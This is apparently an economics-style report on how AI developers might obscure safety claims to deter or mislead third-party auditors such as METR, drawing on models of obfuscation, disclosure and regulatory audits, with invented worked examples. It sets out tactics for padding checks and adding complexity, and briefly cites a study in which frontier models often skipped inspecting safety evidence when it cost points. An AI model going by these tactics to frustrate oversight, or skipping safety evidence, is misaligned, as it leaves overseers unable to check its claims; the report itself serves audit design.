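An auditor depends on the developer much more than a customer does. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific passages and received answers. A developer in this position therefore largely controls how long each check takes, through how quickly its staff reply and how well it organises its files, though none of this suggests that Anthropic was slow.

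The auditor's uncertainty about θ is realistic, because she can't know beforehand how hard a developer's claims are to check. The assumption that θ is the same for every claim may be less realistic. Claims about biological weapons and misalignment may draw on the same records and staff but need different expertise to check. The developer also knows much more about θ than the auditor does, whereas firms in the shopping model know no more about it than buyers do.

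An auditor can see some of a developer's opacity directly. METR had the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, so it could assess both the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR used a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages the public can't see. Redactions don't slow down an auditor who can read the redacted passages, but she will find it much harder to tell whether a developer that took a week to answer a question needed that long. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of economic questions about AI, compares developers to banks. It notes that financial firms tend to game stress tests and that AI firms might have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share.

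Whether the auditor bears the cost of a check depends on her contract. If the developer pays her by the hour, she is paid for the extra time a slow check takes and has no reason to stop. With a fixed fee, or no fee, the extra hours are unpaid. Deadlines also matter. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* states that more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements with the reviewers, but that the team preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. Under a deadline, padding reduces the number of checks the auditor can do, whatever she believes about θ. If padding lengthens each check from 10 hours to 35, she can do two checks in 70 hours instead of seven.

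### An example with one developer

Ellison and Wolitzky don't model an audit of a single developer. The following example is this report's own extension of their model, with invented numbers.

A developer has made 20 claims, and an auditor checks them one at a time. Each check takes 10 + θ + t hours, where t is the padding and θ is now the same for all the developer's claims. Each claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, and finding a false one is worth 600 hours of the auditor's time, so the next check is worth 30 hours to her. She does it if she expects it to take less than 30 hours.

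The true θ is 0, so an unpadded check would take 10 hours. The developer pads the first check by 25 hours, bringing it to 35. The auditor finds that the claim is true and has to decide whether to check another.

| Padding the auditor expects | Inferred θ | Forecast for the next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 + 25 + 0 = 35 hours | Stops |
| 25 hours on the first claim only | 0 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 hours | Goes on |
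| 25 hours on every claim | 0 | 10 + 0 + 25 = 35 hours | Stops |

If she expects no padding, she attributes the whole delay to the subject and stops checking. This is a serious mistake because the other 19 claims would have taken 10 hours each to check, and if the claims are independent, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them is false.

If the auditor expects padding on the first claim only, she subtracts 25 hours, concludes that θ is 0 and continues, because she expects no padding on the next claim. The developer has wasted her time and gained nothing. The shopper also subtracts the padding, but she still stops because she expects the next visit to be padded too and adds the 22 minutes back to her forecast.

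A shop needs signal-jamming because it can't slow down its rival and can only influence what the buyer believes about her next visit. An audited developer also controls how long the later checks take, so it can lengthen them directly. In the last row of the table, the auditor knows that the subject is easy and that the developer caused the delay, but she still stops because the next check will take 35 hours.

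Padding every check is also safer for the developer than padding the first and hoping to mislead her. Suppose the auditor thinks there is some probability q that the delay was a one-off and the next check will take 10 hours, and otherwise expects 35. With only one claim left, she would go on if q were above 20 percent. With 19 left, the second check has an additional benefit: if it takes 10 hours, she knows that the other 18 will too, and each of those is worth 20 hours more than it costs. She should therefore go on if

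30 + (18 × 20)q > 35 − 25q,

which is true whenever q is above about 1.3 percent. Even a faint suspicion justifies one more check. The shopper never searches again just to learn more about θ, because she can already work it out from her first visit. To deter an auditor with a long list of claims, the developer would have to slow down the second check as well, and then the third. A single slow procedure for everything, such as sending every question through the same overworked lawyer, would achieve this.

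A developer that could pad only the first check would be in much the same position as Holmström's manager, who works harder to look able but deceives nobody. Suppose padding has a rising cost c(t), and the developer gains G if the auditor stops. She is undecided when θ is 20, because an unpadded check then takes 30 hours. The developer would add padding until the last hour cost as much as it brought in:

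c′(t) = G × h(20),

where h(20) is the probability density of θ at 20, or roughly how likely θ is to be close to the point where one more hour changes her mind. The auditor would expect this amount and subtract it. She would stop only when θ really was above 20, just as she would have done without any padding.

A developer can also pad some claims more than others. In Petrikaitė's model of a firm with several products, the firm makes a product just hard enough to inspect that customers look at it only if the earlier ones suited them very badly. A developer could leave its strongest claims easy to check and pad the weak ones. If the auditor found that several easy claims were true and lowered her estimate of the chance that each remaining claim is false from 5 percent to 4, the next check would be worth only 24 hours to her. With θ at 0, the developer could then stop her with a little over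 14 hours of padding instead of a little over 20.

### What happens to claims that nobody checks

In the example, the developer benefits from an unchecked claim only if the claim counts in its favour. Shops obfuscate to keep buyers from finding a better offer at a rival. An audited developer has no rival within the audit, so any motive to obfuscate has to come from the *default on unverified claims*, meaning what the auditor concludes about a claim they could not check.

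Suppose that a completed check gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often the audit accepts a claim.

| | Checked | Unchecked, if "accepted unless disproved" | Unchecked, if "rejected unless verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claim | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Unsound claim | 10% | 100% | 0% |

If the audit accepts claims unless it disproves them, preventing the check raises the chance of acceptance by 90 percentage points for an unsound claim and by 10 points for a sound one, which would otherwise risk a mistaken rejection. If the audit rejects claims unless it verifies them, preventing the check lowers the chance of acceptance by 90 points for a sound claim and by 10 points for an unsound one. Under this rule, even a developer with an unsound claim prefers a check, because the claim can be accepted only if the check verifies it by mistake.

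When a developer's claims pass unless disproved, a check that the auditor abandons halfway also counts as a pass. The developer therefore loses nothing when the auditor gives up, whereas a shop loses the sale when a customer gives up halfway.

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, work out a similar problem in full. A designer offers a product that is either good or bad, and can make it simpler or more complex. The customer sees how complex it is but not how much of the complexity the designer added. She then gets an imperfect signal of its quality, which is less accurate for more complex products. Asriyan and colleagues call her optimistic if she would accept the product after an uninformative signal, and pessimistic if she would reject it. These cases correspond to the two defaults.

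The signal-jamming model adds an intermediate case, in which a document is harder to check but the reader doesn't give up. If the error rate rose from 10 to 20 percent, an audit would accept 80 percent of sound claims instead of 90, and 20 percent of unsound claims instead of 10. Making a document slightly harder to check therefore hurts a developer whose claim is sound and helps one whose claim is unsound. In the model, when the reader is optimistic, the designer of a bad product always adds complexity, because the designer gains whether the reader gives up or makes more mistakes. The designer of a good product adds complexity only if the reader gives up easily. When the reader is pessimistic, the designer of a good product always simplifies, while the designer of a bad one simplifies if the reader gives up easily and adds complexity if the reader is persistent.

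A default of "rejected unless verified" thus removes the developer's motive to stop the audit, but not its motive to confuse an auditor who is determined to finish.

An auditor's default can follow from the losses she suffers from different mistakes, even without a written rule. In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) study a certifier who chooses how thoroughly to understand a report before approving or rejecting a product. Suppose that 95 percent of products are good and that the certifier suffers a loss of 1 when she rejects a good one. Approving everything gives her a lower expected loss than rejecting everything if her loss from approving a bad product is less than 19, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. Perez-Richet and Prady say she has a validation bias below 19 and a rejection bias above it.

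They focus on the equilibria that are best for senders of good products. If the certifier has a rejection bias, senders make their reports simpler than they would naturally be. If she has a validation bias, a more complex report makes her less able to recognise a good product, but she also demands less before approving it. If the limit on how well she can understand any report is low enough, her lower standard matters more, and senders make their reports more complex than necessary. This harms society if the public would prefer more caution than the certifier does. That could easily happen if an auditor risked losing access by failing a developer, while others bore the harm from an unsafe model.

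A firm can gain from obfuscation even without rivals. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a single firm that chooses how hard it is for a buyer to learn about its product. If B is her gain from buying a good product and C her loss from buying a bad one, she buys without further information when she thinks the probability that it is good is above C/(B + C). The firm then makes learning prohibitively difficult. Below that threshold, she won't buy without learning more, and the firm's best choice may be to let her learn a little, so that she sometimes buys a bad product by mistake. Raising C can lead the firm to become fully transparent. Linhares and Monte point out that a generous returns policy can therefore backfire, because it lowers C and makes obfuscation profitable. For an auditor, a penalty for approving a claim that later proves false would be comparable to raising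 C.

Auditors can also report that they could not verify a claim, but the effect of this verdict depends on how others respond to it. If a developer can release the model anyway and customers keep buying it, the verdict has the same effect as acceptance.

### Opacity as a signal

In the model, a shopper has no reason to think worse of a shop because it takes a long time to search. A developer, however, often knows whether its claims are sound, and it gains much more from preventing checks when they are not. If padding has any downside for developers, we would expect those with unsound claims to pad more, and an auditor could treat a slow check as a warning.

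A weak warning is enough to defeat the developer's padding. In the example, a 35-hour check is worthwhile once the chance that the next claim is false exceeds 35/600, or 5.8 percent. The auditor starts with an estimate of 5 percent. If slow first checks are a fifth more common when the next claim is false, her estimate rises to 5.9 percent after one, and she continues. Each additional percentage point of suspicion makes the next check worth 6 more hours to her, so the developer has to add 6 more hours of padding to stop her.

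An auditor can judge a developer's claims by its speed only if developers with sound claims are faster. In Perez-Richet and Prady's model, the sender of a bad product can always imitate the sender of a good one, so both choose the same complexity and the certifier learns nothing from it. Developers with sound claims may also have good reasons to be slow, such as keeping dangerous biological details private.

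How much an auditor should infer from opacity depends on how much she already trusted the developer. Asriyan and colleagues find that designers simplify both good and bad products when trust is very low, and add complexity to both when trust is very high. Complexity is a bad sign only at intermediate levels of trust, where good products tend to be simpler. A highly trusted developer may therefore publish a difficult document about a safe model because it doesn't want to risk a misreading.

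Asriyan and colleagues show that if designers could make a good product perfectly easy to verify, all good designers would do so, and customers would recognise any remaining difficulty as a sign of a bad product. AI developers can't make many of their most important claims that easy to verify. Nobody can fully prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to bring it out.

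The firm in Linhares and Monte's model sets the cost of learning about its product before it knows whether the product is good, so a high cost isn't a signal of quality. A developer that settles on its reporting format before running its tests is in a similar position. An auditor has much better grounds for suspicion if the developer changes the format after seeing the results.

### Five predictions

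The shopping model leads to five predictions about AI developers, although some of them apply only to customers or only under one default.

1. Opacity persists even though no reader is fooled. Shoppers make the right allowance for obfuscation, and so does the auditor who expects 25 hours of padding on every claim. If developers obfuscate for this reason, their documents should stay hard to check even when most of the people checking them are experts. This separates the model from the older theories that Asriyan and colleagues describe, in which firms hide bad features from unsophisticated customers. In an audit, the prediction requires a default that lets unchecked claims pass.

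2. Developers offset better checking tools with more opacity. In the one-developer example, with θ at 0, it takes just over 20 hours of padding to stop the auditor. If a new tool cut the unpadded time from 10 hours to 4, the developer would need just over 26. A tool that also halved the time spent on the padding itself would be harder to beat: the developer would need more than 50 hours. AI systems that do the checking may ration their effort too. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), models nearly always inspected safety evidence when it was free to retrieve. With a retrieval cost of 60 points, the inspection rate was 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 18 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment used scenarios chosen because models had inspected little in them before, so these figures don't show how often models skip evidence in general. They do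 suggest that giving the work to an AI won't by itself abolish the stopping rule.

3. Transparent firms gain from opaque rivals. This prediction concerns customers. A developer with a clear card can keep a customer who is only moderately satisfied, because she expects the other cards to be hard work. It would then have little commercial reason to campaign for clearer cards across the industry. Asriyan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about competition: when customers can reach other designers more easily, products become better and simpler. In their model, complexity blurs the customer's view of one product but doesn't make her expect the next to be complex. Which result applies to AI therefore depends on whether a difficult card puts readers off all cards or only off that one.

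4. Opacity need not rise steadily with how bad a firm's offer is. Ellison and Wolitzky's example with four firms shows that this is possible, but they also prove that if obfuscation is cheap enough and shopping becomes tiring enough, obfuscation does rise with price among all the firms that obfuscate at all. For AI developers, the better reason to expect an uneven pattern is that trusted developers with sound claims may add complexity too. Ranking developers by how hard their cards are to check would then be a poor way to rank them by safety.

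5. Deliberate opacity is absent where checking is already prohibitively hard. If an unpadded check took 40 hours, the auditor in the example would never start the next one, and padding would be pointless. Outsiders already can't repeat a test that relies on unpublished data, so a developer gains little by obscuring it further. Padding should instead appear in steps that would otherwise be quick, such as finding a test result or matching it to the right version of the model. The prediction covers only opacity that takes effort. Ellison and Wolitzky observe that when being unhelpful saves a firm money, the firm will be unhelpful whether or not it needs to deter anyone, and they count the resulting delay as part of the intrinsic cost. A clear system card takes staff time to write, so a developer in a hurry will publish a confusing one without meaning to stop anybody from checking it.

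## Disclosure theory and the experiments on complex reports

An older theory predicts that sellers with good news will make it easy to check, and that the others will have to follow. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result independently in the same year. Milgrom's buyers assume that anything a salesman holds back is unfavourable to his product. If they can also easily verify whatever he shows them, every seller except the worst loses money by staying silent, so nearly everyone discloses. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI developers, those with sound claims would make them easy to check, and readers could take any remaining opacity as an admission that the claims were unsound.

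### Unravelling with five grades

Suppose a product comes in five equally common grades, and a buyer pays $100 for each grade level she expects it to have. A seller can prove his product's grade for free but can't fake it. A seller who stays silent gets the average value of all the silent sellers' products.

| Round | Silent sellers | Price a silent seller gets | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
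| 1 | Grades 1 to 5 | $300 | Grades 4 and 5 |
| 2 | Grades 1 to 3 | $200 | Grade 3 |
| 3 | Grades 1 and 2 | $150 | Grade 2 |
| 4 | Grade 1 | $100 | Nobody |

Buyers who understand the game go straight to the last row and pay a silent seller $100. The result needs several conditions.

- Sellers know their own grade, and buyers know that they do. Otherwise a silent seller may simply have nothing to report. An AI developer can be in this position after an inconclusive test.
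- Sellers can't lie.
- Proof is free. If it cost $60, a grade 2 seller would keep $140 by disclosing and get $150 by staying silent, so grades 1 and 2 would both stay silent.
- Everyone agrees on which grades are better. A test showing that a model is very capable may please customers and alarm regulators, so a developer may not know whether publishing it will help.
- Buyers are sceptical. If half of them paid $300 for any product whose seller stayed silent, a silent grade 2 seller would get $225 on average and would have no reason to disclose.
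- Buyers can understand what a seller shows them, without effort or mistakes.

Complexity violates the last condition. A report can be true and complete and still leave a buyer unsure of the grade because she doesn't have time to finish it or misunderstands it. Since the seller has disclosed everything, she can't infer the grade from what the seller left out.

Breaking this condition isn't enough to stop unravelling, however, because a sceptical buyer could treat a report she can't follow exactly as she treats silence. Grade 5 sellers would then write simply so that nobody mistook them for worse ones, grade 4 sellers would copy them, and so on until only grade 1 sellers wrote complex reports. Complexity can survive with fully rational readers if nobody can write a simple report on the subject, or if readers blame the subject for the difficulty, as the shopper does in the signal-jamming model.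 Otherwise, readers must be making mistakes, either about why a report is complex or about how well they have understood it. These explanations are hard to tell apart in real documents, but in a laboratory the experimenter decides how hard the subject is.

### Laboratory tests of silence and complexity

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a game much like the five-grade example. One player, the sender, privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

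Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. They hid more when they expected receivers to guess higher about undisclosed numbers. These expectations were accurate on average, so senders were exploiting a real weakness. Receivers also stated their beliefs about the hidden numbers, and many overestimated them. Their guesses followed from these beliefs, so they were misinterpreting silence rather than playing carelessly. The error persisted when receivers didn't get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

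In *Complex Disclosure*, the same three economists removed the option of silence. Senders had to report their number truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. The simplest report was the number itself. A complex one was a string of positive and negative numbers that added up to it, and the receiver had a minute to work out the total. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, which was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

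A receiver who knew which senders choose complexity, and how often she made arithmetic mistakes, would have adjusted her guesses to be right on average, and senders as a group would have gained nothing. Random mistakes alone therefore can't explain the senders' gain. Receivers must have misjudged either which senders choose complexity or how often they themselves made mistakes.

Suppose that the numbers run from 1 to 10 and average 5.5, but that the numbers behind complex reports average only 3. A receiver adds up a long string and gets 8. Totals like this are right 60 percent of the time, and the rest of the time they tell her nothing. (These figures are invented.)

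| Receiver | What she believes | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Her total is 60 percent reliable, and complex reports average 3 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 |
| Naive | Her total is 60 percent reliable, and complex reports average 5.5 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 7.0 |
| Overconfident | Her total is 95 percent reliable, and complex reports average 3 | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.75 |

A warning that senders use complexity to hide low numbers would help the naive receiver. The overconfident receiver already knows this and would need to learn how often she is wrong.

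The evidence doesn't settle which mistake the receivers made. In an earlier draft, Jin, Luca and Martin blamed overconfidence and reported that receivers understood that complexity hides bad news. In the published version, they conclude only that either naivety or overconfidence could be responsible, based on regressions and on a model of receivers' reasoning fitted to the receivers' guesses.

The experiment gives very clear evidence of intent, because a simple report was always available and a sender had no reason to choose a long string except to influence the guess. It is less clear how far the receivers' mistakes carry over to audits. Receivers had a minute to solve an arithmetic problem and couldn't ask the sender anything, whereas an auditor such as METR can question the developer.

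Readers who could understand a complex document may also decide not to try. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a "beauty contest" game, in which players do well by matching what the others do. They proved that sophisticated players will sometimes ignore a disclosure they could have understood, because they want to match players who can't understand it. In the laboratory, this pressure to coordinate made sophisticated subjects less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially when they thought others wouldn't follow it. An investor who profits by anticipating other investors might behave this way, but an auditor has less reason to, since her job is to judge the claim correctly whatever others believe.

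### Obfuscation by online retailers

Pricewatch, a price-comparison website for computer parts, listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. Dozens of small retailers got most of their customers from it. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) describe a long contest between the website, which made search easy, and retailers that still tried to hide information from shoppers.

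Pricewatch at first sorted its lists by item price alone. It became fairly common for a retailer to list a memory module at $1 and reveal a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer ground shipping for no more than a set amount, $11 for memory modules. One company then gave ground orders a lower packing priority and warned that they might take two weeks to arrive. Other retailers made the price they had listed on Pricewatch very hard to find on their own sites, and in a few cases Ellison and Ellison never found it. Pricewatch added a "buy now" button meant to lead straight to the advertised product. It also began to sort by the price including shipping, which seemed to work for customers happy with ground delivery.

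This history fits the prediction that firms offset better search tools with more obfuscation, but the last step suggests they can't always do so.

To measure the effects, Ellison and Ellison recorded Pricewatch's lists every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 and combined the lists with sales and cost data from a firm that ran two of the retail sites. Each site sold memory modules in low, medium and high quality, and Pricewatch listed the price of the low-quality one. A 1 percent rise in that price reduced a site's sales of the low-quality module by 17 to 33 percent, depending on the type of module. For the type with the most data, falling from first to seventh place on the list cut sales of the low-quality module by 83 percent. It also cut sales of the medium-quality module by 66 percent and of the high-quality one by 51 percent, even with the prices of those modules held constant.

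The two sites sold identical products, which made it possible to test how much customers knew about prices. Someone who wanted a medium-quality module and knew every price would have compared the two sites' prices for that module and ignored their positions on the list of cheap modules. But buyers of the better modules tended to choose the site whose cheap module ranked higher. They had evidently used the list to pick a site without learning all the prices. This is good evidence of incomplete search, but it doesn't prove that obfuscation was the cause, because even a clear website takes time to read.

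With customers this sensitive to price, a simple pricing rule implies a markup of about 3 to 6 percent, but the firm's average markup was about 12 percent. Ellison and Ellison attribute much of the difference to add-on pricing, which means advertising a poor product at a low price and persuading customers to upgrade on the site. Their later review, *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment*, explains why competition doesn't eliminate this profit.

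Suppose that the three modules cost a retailer $50, $55 and $60, and that it prices the better two at $15 and $25 above the cheapest. If it charges $55 for the cheapest, it sells 30, 30 and 20 modules and earns $1,000. If it charges $49, it sells 300, 70 and 40. It then has more than five times as many customers, but most of the new ones don't upgrade, and it earns only $890. (The review gives $930, an arithmetic error.) Retailers therefore have little reason to cut the price of the cheap module far below cost, and they keep some of the profit on upgrades. In the 2009 data, when a site was first on a list, 63 percent of its sales of larger modules were of the cheap kind, compared with 35 percent when it was tenth.

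When Ellison and Ellison allowed for this effect, they predicted markups of 8 to 13 percent, within two percentage points of the actual figure for three of the four module types. Add-on pricing can raise profits even if customers correctly work out every price, so these markups don't show that retailers misled anyone. They also don't show how much retailers gained by making their sites slow to search, because nobody knows how customers would have behaved if the sites had been clear.

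The evidence of intent comes from the practices themselves. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for charging $40 to ship a $1 module, particularly once retailers had found ways around the cap. Other practices are weaker evidence. Several sites compared their modules' specifications, but Ellison and Ellison saw none that explained what "CAS latency" meant or whether a customer should care. They had the impression that many sites were intentionally confusing, but a retailer might also leave out an explanation through carelessness.

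### Annual reports and retail investments

Company reports resemble system cards more closely than shop websites do, because a company has to describe a complicated subject to readers with very different levels of expertise. The best-known study is Feng Li's *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (2008), which measured the reports of US companies by their length and by the Fog index:

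Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A report with 25 words per sentence and 20 percent long words has a Fog score of 18. Li found that companies with lower earnings had longer reports with higher Fog scores.

Li's finding is only a correlation. Managers may write badly to hide a bad year, but a loss can also take more explaining than a profit, as the accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield pointed out in response. In the shopping model's terms, Li measured the total difficulty and couldn't separate the intrinsic cost from the obfuscation. The Fog index also counts any long word as difficult, even one that every investor knows.

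Aghamolla and Smith (2022), however, find in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that the complexity of a company's reports doesn't rise or fall steadily with its performance. They note that managers seem to use complex reports sometimes to obfuscate and sometimes to inform. In their model, investors differ in sophistication and a manager can have either motive. A long system card is similarly ambiguous, since the detail that puts off a customer may be what an expert needs.

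Investors do seem to charge companies more for capital when their reports are hard to read. According to a summary of this research by the American Association for Physician Leadership, companies with poor readability scores paid an average of 0.57 percentage points more for equity capital between 1995 and 2017. Another study in the summary found that they paid 0.77 points more for debt. If investors were entirely naive about complexity, they would have no reason to charge more for it. However, these are also correlations, and companies with complicated reports may simply be riskier.

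The same summary mentions a study that found that companies with more complex annual filings have longer and more expensive audits. A financial auditor who faces a difficult company apparently spends longer and charges for it, rather than stopping early as the shopper does. That fits an auditor whose client pays for her time and who has to give an opinion before her work is finished. But complicated companies would take longer to audit even if their reports were clear, so the study can't show that the writing caused the delay.

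In finance, Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée come closest to separating a seller's choices from the difficulty of the subject. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017) covers about 55,000 structured products that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. A structured product pays a return set by a formula, such as 8 percent a year unless a share index falls below a certain level. Célérier and Vallée measured each product's complexity from the text of its formula. Banks advertised higher headline rates on the more complex products and earned higher markups on them.

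A bank writes the formula itself, so it can't blame the complexity on its subject as easily as a company with a bad year can. The authors also found that banks offered more complex products when interest rates were low, when a high advertised rate would be most tempting. This makes a deliberate sales strategy plausible, but it doesn't show that the banks meant to confuse anyone. A bank might add conditions mainly to afford the headline rate, and be happy to profit from the confusion they cause.

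### Mistaken readers, rational readers and auditors

Household investors could easily be making the same mistakes as the receivers in the laboratory. Other kinds of opacity don't depend on mistakes. In *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, buyers are fully rational and, as in Stahl's model, only some of them have search costs. Firms gain by making it harder for visitors to tell how well a product suits them, as in Whitmeyer's model, but here they can also lose customers by doing so.

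Suppose that a buyer with a search cost will stop at any product she expects to be worth at least 0.6 to her. A firm can keep buyers who value its product at 0.55 by giving them the same message as an equal number who value it at 0.65, so that they all expect 0.6. However, a buyer at 0.65 who visits every firm may now choose a rival. Firms may hide only a narrow range of values below the stopping point when there are few of them, but they hide every value below it when there are many, because a buyer who leaves is unlikely to come back. Strong competition therefore doesn't lead to full disclosure, even if search costs are very small.

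The table sorts these mechanisms by the reader each one requires, and considers whether an auditor would be that reader.

| Mechanism | Reader it requires | Would it work on an auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about bad results | One who isn't sceptical enough about silence | Probably not, since she can ask for the results |
| Complexity that passes as innocent | One who is naive about the writer's motives | Probably not |
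| Complexity that causes unnoticed errors | One who is overconfident | Possibly |
| Slow checks | Rational, with limited time | Yes, if she bears the cost and unchecked claims pass |
| Blurred information in a search market | Rational, choosing between sellers | No, as she has no rival to visit |
| Add-on pricing | Rational, with customers who differ in price sensitivity | No |
| Coordinated inattention | Rational, but rewarded for matching others | Only if she is afraid to stand alone |

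Overconfidence is a more realistic danger for an auditor than naivety, which is unlikely because part of her job is to suspect that a developer wants to look good. The receivers in the silence experiment did worse without repeated feedback, and an AI auditor gets very little. If she wrongly accepts a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with a weapon, she may never find out. A financial auditor at least learns of some mistakes when a company collapses or has to correct its accounts.

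Expertise may not protect an auditor, since she can know biology well and still overestimate how well she can judge whether testers drew out a model's full ability. A developer that wanted to exploit this would gain more from a document she could read to the end and believe she had understood than from an obviously impenetrable one, which would lead a sceptical auditor to ask questions.

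## Opacity as a way to weaken an audit

An auditor can finish every check on her list and still miss a problem. A developer that expects an audit may therefore keep its systems hard to understand simply to lower the chance that the audit finds anything. This is the main rival to signal-jamming as an explanation of opacity, and it doesn't require the auditor to give up early or misjudge how long the next check will take.

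*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) develops this argument for one firm and one regulator. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), concludes that audits may even encourage the spread of black-box algorithms.

### The firm's choice

The firm uses an algorithm that earns a fixed revenue but may harm the public, for instance by making illegal decisions that nobody at the firm intended. Lambin and Raizonville call such harm misconduct. The firm chooses x and p to minimise its expected cost:

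C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F.

Some of these letters had other meanings in the shopping model. Here:

- x is explainability, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how easily people, whether the firm's managers or the regulator, can identify misconduct by the algorithm. Without regulation, the firm would leave x at its natural level, x₀.
- C(x) is the cost of moving away from x₀ in either direction. A clearer algorithm may be less accurate, and making one more obscure takes engineers' time.
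- p is the probability that the algorithm complies with the rules.
- Ψ(x, p) (psi) is the cost of achieving that probability, for example through internal audits. It rises with p and falls with x, because a firm that understands its algorithm can correct it more cheaply.
- m is the audit rate, the probability that the regulator audits the firm.
- η(x) (eta) is the probability that an audit detects misconduct if there is any. It may rise with x. Audits never convict an innocent firm.
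- F is the fine.

The last term of the formula is the expected fine, since the firm pays only if there is misconduct, an audit takes place and the audit detects it.

Explainability therefore makes it cheaper for the firm to comply, but it may also make the firm easier to catch. At the firm's best choice, a small change in x leaves the total cost unchanged, so

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − η′(x)(1 − p)mF.

Here −Ψₓ is what an extra unit of explainability saves in compliance costs, and the last term is what it adds to the expected fine. C is lowest at x₀, so C′ is negative below x₀ and positive above it. The firm chooses a level below x₀, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation, whenever

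η′(x)(1 − p)mF > −Ψₓ.

Suppose an extra unit of explainability saves 2 in compliance costs and η′ is 0.6. The chance of misconduct is 10 percent, the audit rate is 50 percent and the fine is 100. The extra unit adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 3 to the expected fine, which is more than it saves, so the firm obfuscates. With a fine of 50, it adds only 1.5, so the firm makes its algorithm clearer.

The level the firm chooses depends on C. The following table shows its choices if x₀ is 0.5 and C(x) = 2.5(x − 0.5)², assuming that audits would detect half of all misconduct at x₀.

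| Fine | Compliance saving per unit | Added fines per unit | Chosen x | Misconduct an audit detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 56% |

Doubling the fine raises a guilty firm's expected penalty by only about a third, from 14 to 19 (0.5 × 0.38 × 100).

If misconduct causes harm of 1,000 and an audit can prevent it, an extra unit of explainability is worth 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 32 to society. When explainability helps auditors more, the public gains more from it and the firm wants it less. However, *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows that requiring every algorithm to be fully transparent is inefficient if the best algorithms are complex enough and the firm's aims don't differ too much from the regulator's.

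### When larger fines reduce obfuscation

The example holds compliance and the audit rate fixed. When both can adjust, a larger fine may have the opposite effect. For one set of cost functions, with Ψ = p²/(a + x), Lambin and Raizonville find that the firm obfuscates if

η′ > η³KF/4,

where K is the harm from misconduct and a is a constant. A higher fine makes this condition harder to meet.

Suppose K and a are both 1 and the natural level of x is now 0, where η is 0.5 and η′ is 0.6.

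| | Fine of 4 | Fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misconduct | 67% | 17% |
| Audit rate | 33% | 8% |
| Compliance saving per unit of x | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Added fines per unit of x | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Firm's response | Obfuscates | Becomes clearer |

With the larger fine, the firm works much harder to comply, so it has less to hide and benefits more from an algorithm it understands. The regulator also audits less. A larger fine therefore increases opacity only if it does little to improve the firm's behaviour.

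Lambin and Raizonville also consider a firm and a regulator that are equally good at understanding the algorithm. The firm then invests in clarity only if it is more likely to comply than not. (They put the threshold at two-thirds, but their cost function gives one half.) If audits can't detect any misconduct at the natural level of explainability, the firm neither obfuscates nor tries to comply. The signal-jamming model also predicts no deliberate opacity where checking already has no chance of working.

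### Regulatory opportunism

So far the regulator can't see how explainable an algorithm is before auditing it, so the audit rate doesn't depend on x. Suppose a new law makes firms disclose this. The regulator can now direct audits to where they prevent the most harm, which is (1 − p) × η × K per audit on average. With K at 1,000:

| Firm | Chance of misconduct | Chance an audit detects it | Harm prevented per audit |
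|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Transparent, but no better behaved | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Transparent and better behaved | 4% | 80% | 32 |

If transparency mostly makes firms easier to catch, the regulator audits transparent firms more because audits work better on them. Lambin and Raizonville call this *regulatory opportunism*. If transparency mostly helps firms comply, the regulator takes it as a sign of good behaviour and audits them less.

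The firm foresees this. Under mandatory disclosure, an extra unit of explainability also changes the expected fine by (1 − p)Fη × m′(x), where m′(x) is the change in the audit rate. In the earlier example with a fine of 50, the firm wanted a clearer algorithm because the benefit of an extra unit of explainability, 2, was more than the 1.5 it added to the expected fine. Suppose η is 0.5 and the audit rate rises by 0.4 for each unit of explainability. This adds another 0.1 × 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 to the expected fine. The total increase is then 2.5, which is more than the benefit of 2, so the firm obfuscates. If the audit rate fell by 0.4 instead, the total increase would be only 0.5, and the firm would make its algorithm clearer than before.

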